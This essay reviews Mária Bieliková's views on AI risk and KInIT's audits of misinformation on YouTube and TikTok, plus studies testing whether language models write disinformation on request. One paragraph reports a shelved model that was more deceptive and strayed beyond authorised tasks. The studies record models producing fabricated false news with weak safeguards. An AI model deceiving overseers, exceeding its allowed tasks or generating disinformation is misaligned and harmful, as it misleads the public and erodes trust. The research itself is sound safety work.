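Bieliková supports regulation but has said less than the commission about what it should contain. She discussed the need for it in an interview with the Slovak site Živé.sk, according to KInIT's *Mária Bieliková about the future of artificial intelligence* (2024). In December 2024, four months after the AI Act came into force, she told Beňo that Europe must balance the uncertainty of any new technology against the wish to understand it and try new approaches. She said that both researchers and the people who check their compliance need the courage to experiment while respecting fundamental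 values. She did not say which of the Act's duties, if any, upset this balance.

In the same interview she said the biggest threat was the use of AI to cause harm directly or to influence people's opinions and actions without their noticing. Her concern about unnoticed influence is close to the commission's concern about subliminal techniques, and her institute also studies such influence. She called the flood of unverified opinion online "a ticking bomb". She told McCormick, in *The AI of the future*, an undated radio interview, that AI could be both a great benefit and a tool of the surveillance state. The outcome depends partly on who controls it and partly on the principles that guide its development now.

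Bieliková spoke most clearly about the pace of AI in an interview with WeLiveSecurity in early 2025. She said that slowing AI down was not possible "without a paradigm shift", because wealth is concentrated in private companies and the world is racing in several fields at once. In her view, progress slows only when people have had enough of the results and find it hard to improve on them, or when money and other resources run out. This is part of her argument for spending as much on research into AI's effects as on the technology, since that research has to speed up if AI development doesn't slow down. She also wants limits on AI's use.

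Events in late 2026 support much of this but not all of it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow frontier AI development, according to Teraz.sk's *OSN žiada okamžitú reguláciu AI kvôli existenčným rizikám pre ľudstvo* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. So a company can hold a model back for safety reasons, which Bieliková did not list among the causes of a slowdown. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and one cancelled release does not amount to an industry-wide slowdown.

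On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Rivals had not agreed to it. If they did, and somebody could verify their compliance, Bieliková might reasonably call this the paradigm shift she had in mind. She did not define the term, which makes her claim hard to disprove, but her reasons suggest she meant a change in what companies and countries gain by racing.

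She was also cautious about what AI could do. In December 2024 she told Beňo that a model "has no understanding of what it is doing at all". A few weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 models, she said that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, was "not quite there with current technology". She accepted that machines already did some reasoning and beat people in many tests, but thought they lacked consciousness and real understanding.

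Her examples of what AI could do, such as helping with certain programming tasks and answering questions, now look modest. *Why would you ruin your career?* in Live Science reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof is computer-checked. The agents may still not have understood it in Bieliková's sense, which concerns what happens inside a model as well as how well it performs. But we clearly can't predict which problems AI can solve from its lack of understanding in that sense.

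Her related view, that AI has no agenda of its own but the people behind it do, is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it is less helpful for predicting accidents. According to the Reuters report, the model that OpenAI shelved was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Such behaviour can do damage even if nobody at the company wants it and the model has no intentions in any human sense.

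Bieliková has been less dismissive of extinction risk than the commission. When WeLiveSecurity asked her about AI as an existential threat, she spoke of "significant risks" and said that neither individuals nor society were ready for this kind of automation. She neither endorsed the idea of an existential threat nor called it a distraction. She warned twice that AI could help to create synthetic organisms, which might be useful but could also cause pandemics. She did not estimate how likely this was or say which step AI would make easier. A pandemic started by a laboratory organism is the kind of danger that supporters of a pause worry about, and limits on how people use chatbots would be only part of what is needed to prevent it.

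She and the commission agree most closely on children's use of chatbots. In the same interview, she observed that the law forbids selling alcohol to the young, yet adults often don't hesitate to let children talk to AI systems that the children can easily mistake for humans and trust completely. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways that cause significant harm, but it sets no minimum age for using a chatbot. In its December 2025 plan, the ministry MIRRI SR promised a separate law to protect minors, with a preferred age limit of 16 for social networks and protection from deepfakes, but the outline does not mention an age limit for chatbots.

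## Measuring misinformation on YouTube and disinformation from language models

Bieliková ranks the hidden shaping of opinion among AI's greatest threats. She told WeLiveSecurity that she and her colleagues had begun discussing AI and disinformation almost ten years earlier, when the subject was fairly academic and the malicious examples they saw were mainly about health. They "had no idea" how much influence it would come to have. She thinks AI helps to spread falsehoods about climate change but can also show people what may happen to the planet if they carry on as they are.

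It is hard to observe an opinion changing and harder to prove what changed it, so KInIT's researchers measure earlier stages. They record how much misinformation (false content) platforms show people and test how readily language models write disinformation (false content spread to deceive). Bieliková is an author of only some of these studies.

### Fifty runs on YouTube

In a filter bubble, recommendations narrow to content like what a person has already watched. Earlier studies had found that watching conspiracy videos on YouTube leads to more of them being recommended. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, tested whether watching videos that debunk the conspiracies would reverse this. Bieliková is the last of the paper's ten authors.

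They ran an audit in which automated accounts behaved like people and researchers recorded what the platform showed the accounts. The accounts follow a script, which makes it easier to separate the platform's influence from users' own preferences than it would be with real viewers, who choose what to click.

The team chose five false beliefs: that the American authorities knew about or arranged the 9/11 attacks, that NASA staged the moon landing, that aircraft trails are dangerous chemicals, that the Earth is flat, and that vaccines cause illnesses such as autism. In March 2021 they carried out ten runs for each topic, 50 in all. They reused accounts after deleting the viewing history, having checked in a small test that this removed the personalisation. All the accounts had the same date of birth, gave no gender and appeared to be in Virginia. Each run had four steps:

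1. The bot saved YouTube's home page and ran five searches on its topic, such as "flat earth proof". It waited 20 minutes after each search so that one would not affect the next.
2. It watched 40 popular videos promoting the false belief, for up to 30 minutes each. After every video it saved the recommendations beside it and the home page, and after every second video it repeated the searches.
3. It watched 40 videos debunking the belief and recorded the same things.
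4. It deleted its history.

The bots came across 17,405 different videos. Five annotators from the team watched 2,914 of them and found that 244 promoted misinformation, 628 debunked or mocked it, 184 discussed it without taking a side and 1,829 were unrelated to it. They could not classify the other 29, some of which YouTube had removed. The annotators labelled every search result, but only the recommendations beside the first two promoting videos and the last two videos of each kind. They did not label the home page videos because these were too numerous and varied.

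People can disagree about whether a video promotes a conspiracy or merely discusses it. At least two team members labelled each of the earlier study's videos, and their agreement was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. After that, one person labelled each video and a colleague reviewed the difficult cases.

### The misinformation score

A promoting video counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a debunking one as −1. For recommendations, the score is the average. For search results, the team used a weighted average in which higher-ranked videos count for more:

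score = [n·x₁ + (n − 1)·x₂ + … + 1·xₙ] ÷ [n(n + 1) ÷ 2]

Here n is the number of results and x₁ is the value of the top one. Suppose a search returns four videos in this order: promoting, neutral, debunking, debunking. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the score is (4 + 0 − 2 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.1. A plain average would be −0.25, which does not reflect the conspiracy video's position at the top. Reversing the order lowers the weighted score to −0.6.

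Both scores run from −1 (all videos debunk misinformation) to 1 (all promote it). A score of 0 can describe a page of neutral videos or an even mix of promoting and debunking ones, so the share of each kind is often more informative than the score.

### What the bots saw

YouTube's search results did not get worse after bots watched 40 conspiracy videos. The average search score was −0.39 at the start, −0.42 after the videos promoting conspiracy theories and −0.46 after the ones debunking them. Tomlein and colleagues concluded that YouTube's search did not put the bots in a filter bubble.

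Recommendations were more sensitive to what the bots had watched:

| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat Earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

The share of videos promoting misinformation rose from 14 to 43 per cent for the 9/11 topic, then fell back to 13 per cent. For vaccines, it rose from 2 to 13 per cent, then fell to zero. These were the only two topics on which recommendations got significantly worse. Recommendations on the moon landing seemed to improve while the bots watched conspiracy videos, but the change was not statistically significant.

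The bubble counted as "burst" if the score was better after the debunking videos than at the end of the promoting ones. By this measure, the bots burst it on every topic except the moon landing. But on chemtrails and the flat Earth, no clear bubble had formed beforehand, and the improvement came from additional debunking videos, so saying the bots burst a bubble there slightly overstates the result.

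The audit also had no group of bots that switched to unrelated videos, such as ones about football or cookery, so we can't tell whether debunking videos are especially useful or whether a change of subject would have worked just as well.

### Comparison with 2019 and the follow-up

The team's audit repeated part of an earlier one by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, which used data from mid-2019. YouTube had since promised to act against harmful conspiracy theories, so Tomlein and colleagues expected less misinformation. Overall, they found no significant change. The average search score went from −0.46 to −0.42 and the average recommendation score from −0.07 to −0.04.

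Moon landing recommendations improved, while vaccine results got worse in both search and recommendations. On the topic of vaccines, 77 per cent of the videos that YouTube lined up to play next in 2019 debunked misinformation. In 2021 only 19 per cent did, and the share promoting misinformation had risen from 1 to 11 per cent. The pandemic had brought a flood of new vaccine videos, so this need not mean that YouTube's software had become worse. Search results for chemtrails changed partly because Lana Del Rey had released a song with the word in its title. The two audits also differed in some ways, such as the number of videos the bots watched, but the lack of overall progress is still a reasonable finding.

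The same team, with one more author, followed up with a journal article, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2023), again with Bieliková as last author. They used the hand-labelled videos to train a program to sort videos into promoting, debunking and neutral. This classifier was right 82 per cent of the time. They could then label the remaining videos, including those from the home page, and follow the bots throughout a run instead of comparing a few points.

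Automatic labelling makes it practical to repeat audits, but its errors matter most when misinformation is rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 videos promote a conspiracy, about the same proportion as in the hand-labelled set. If the program wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other 920 as conspiracy videos, it adds 46 false cases to the 80 real ones.

Srba and colleagues also found that misinformation dropped suddenly once the bots began watching debunking videos. They took this as a sign that recommendations depend heavily on the video playing at that moment. This somewhat weakens the evidence for bubbles bursting, because in the 2021 comparison the "before" recommendations appeared beside a conspiracy video and the "after" ones beside a debunking video. Part of the improvement may come from YouTube placing similar videos next to each other. The evidence that bubbles form is cleaner, because both measurements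 came from recommendations beside conspiracy videos.

### Exposure and belief

The bots watched videos from a fixed list and did not like, comment, subscribe or click on YouTube's recommendations. They watched 40 videos in a row on chemtrails, which few people do. A real viewer might leave the subject sooner or pick the most extreme recommendation every time.

It is also unclear how much the videos would persuade anyone, because the YouTube audits measure only the opportunity to influence opinions, while Bieliková's claim is about the influence itself. Some viewers watch flat-Earth videos to laugh at them, and a rebuttal may not change a convinced believer's mind. Tomlein and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers say people's own biases isolate them more than algorithms do. Discover Magazine's *How to Burst A Filter Bubble* noted that follow-up research on how and when real people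 fall for misinformation will not be easy.

### Later audits of TikTok

KInIT has since studied TikTok, in papers that do not list Bieliková as an author. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent roughly nine person-months repeating audits from about three years earlier for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. In the original audits, two bots that behaved identically saw feeds that were 35 per cent similar, measured by hashtags. By early 2025 the similarity had fallen to 10 per cent. Earlier researchers had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but the KInIT team found that watching a video for longer had the largest effect.

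That second difference may not be real. When the team asked TikTok for its records of the accounts, most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing, so the recommender system may never have received them. TikTok also banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Outside auditors have little control over these problems, which is a good argument for giving researchers protected access.

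*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used more lifelike bots in an audit run in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to determine whether the simulated user would be interested. If so, the bot watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. The 68 accounts, all apparently in the United States, spent up to about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed.

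The researchers gave 32 of the bot accounts an initial interest in one divisive topic, with eight accounts per topic and four on each side. These bots also liked any cookery video that came up. Over 15 days, the eight climate accounts saw six climate videos between them. The vaccine accounts saw 126 videos on their topic, the flat-Earth accounts 735 and the US politics accounts 5,117. Cookery gradually displaced the first three topics in the feeds, but not politics.

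Bots that had started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of about two videos on the subject over the whole period. This looks better than YouTube in 2021, although the platforms and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. It does not show that TikTok recognises falsehoods, because half the climate accounts were set up to prefer videos that accept climate change, and those disappeared too. TikTok may be recommending fewer videos on whole subjects, or it may have responded to the bots' preference for cookery. Popularity alone does not seem to explain the result, since hashtags on vaccines were about as popular as those on US politics.

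Four other accounts liked political videos from both sides. They received mostly videos opposing the American right, and the imbalance grew slightly. Earlier studies around the 2024 election had found a tilt to the right. Pecher and colleagues think events during their audit may explain the result, and four accounts are too few to support a general claim about TikTok's politics.

The institute has also used the method to audit advertising. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial content on TikTok strongly matched the interests of under-age accounts, with profiling five to eight times stronger than in formal advertising to adults. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to undergo independent audits.

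### Can audit bots influence real users?

Bieliková told Beňo that one dilemma in auditing social media with bots is how to avoid influencing real users "in any way". A bot that watches a conspiracy video adds to the video's view count, and the platform may then recommend it to more people.

For the YouTube audit, the team chose only videos with at least 1,000 views. With ten runs per topic, the bots added about ten views to each video, raising its view count by at most 1 per cent. The team also deleted the bots' histories and told annotators not to watch a video online more than once, or twice if they needed to check it. The researchers worried about the annotators, who had to spend long periods with conspiracy videos, so they scheduled breaks and gave them a questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs. None of the annotators showed a tendency towards such beliefs at the end.

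Her worry applies more strongly to the TikTok bots, which liked and bookmarked videos as well as watching them. Pecher and colleagues list this among the main risks of the 36 they identified in workshops with ethicists and lawyers. They responded by using as few bots as possible, which helps but conflicts with the need for enough accounts to get a reliable result. The bots may also break TikTok's terms of service, but the researchers argue that the Digital Services Act permits this for studies of systemic risks, such as polarisation.

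### Disinformation written by language models

In 2023 Bieliková's team tested whether ten language models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2, would produce false content on request. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues reported the results in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), with Bieliková as last author. The models are all now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

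The researchers took 20 false narratives from professional fact-checkers. The narratives covered COVID-19, other health topics, the war in Ukraine, American elections and regional stories, such as a claim that the EU wants to force its citizens to eat insects. Each model wrote six English "news articles" on each narrative, giving 1,200 texts. Two team members rated each of the 840 texts from seven of the models on how well it was written, whether it supported or denied the narrative, and whether it offered new arguments.

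Most of the models usually supported the narrative, often with invented names, events or statistics. Only two of the seven, Falcon and ChatGPT, ever refused or added a warning. Falcon refused 35 of its 120 requests and added warnings to 11 articles, while ChatGPT refused three and added 12 warnings. Among three versions of GPT-3, the larger ones wrote better articles and supported the falsehoods more. Models were also more compliant on regional narratives, perhaps because their training data contained fewer rebuttals. This is a concern for a small country like Slovakia, though the study did not test Slovak.

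GPT-4 rated the other three models' articles. Its ratings matched people's fairly well on whether a text supported a narrative, but it was poor at judging individual texts. For example, it found 52 warnings in Falcon's articles, while people found 11. Its ratings probably made the newer models look safer than they were. Even so, it counted 42 refusals by Llama-2, which suggests that developers could train a capable model to decline such requests more often.

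The researchers rated the articles' style and arguments but did not test whether the articles convinced anyone, although they call them "convincing" in the abstract. They listed persuasiveness among the things they had not considered.

KInIT next studied articles tailored to particular audiences, in work that does not list Bieliková as an author. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) collected 2,268 articles from six models, covering six false narratives and seven broad groups of readers, such as students, parents and people in rural areas. Gemma refused about two-thirds of the requests. None of the other models refused more than about one in six, and their articles mostly supported the false narratives. The researchers concluded that the safeguards in most of the models did not work properly.

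Zugecova and colleagues distinguish a model's potential for harm from the actual threat. Somebody who wants to mislead parents still has to reach them, for instance through popular accounts, which a language model does not provide. The researchers also cite work in which targeting messages at small groups had only limited persuasive effects. Their study therefore supports the part of Bieliková's concern that tailored falsehoods had become easy to produce, but it does not show how many people those falsehoods persuade.

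Vykopal and colleagues released their code and articles, arguing that anyone could produce similar texts with ChatGPT for about ten dollars. Zugecova and colleagues later withheld their prompts and the code that generated the articles, and share the dataset only on request for non-commercial research. This later policy seems wiser because other researchers can still check the analysis.

### Detection and fact-checking

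Vykopal and colleagues also tested whether software could tell the 1,200 machine-written articles from 73 false articles written by people. A team led by KInIT's Dominik Macko had trained the best detector on other news. Given one text of each kind, it would rate the machine-written one as more machine-like about 97 per cent of the time. But Vykopal's team had set the detector's threshold using the same articles they tested it on, and they did not try to disguise the texts. They describe the result as a theoretical maximum.

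Even a good detector raises many false alarms when machine-written articles are scarce. Suppose it catches 93 per cent of them and wrongly flags 7 per cent of human-written ones. Given 1,000 human-written articles and 20 machine-written ones, it would flag about 70 human-written articles and 19 machine-written ones. It also would not identify lies that people write themselves, and many honest writers now use language models.

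An alternative is to look at the claim instead of the author. Bieliková and four colleagues from the YouTube audit had earlier built FireAnt, a system that detects and monitors medical misinformation claim by claim. Software of this kind generally compares a new text with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. If it can match meanings across languages, it could link a Slovak post about vaccines to an existing fact-check in English or Polish, so a small team wouldn't have to repeat the work. But it can't help with a claim that nobody has checked. It must also distinguish a post that spreads a falsehood from one that quotes it to refute it, as the annotators had to do on YouTube.
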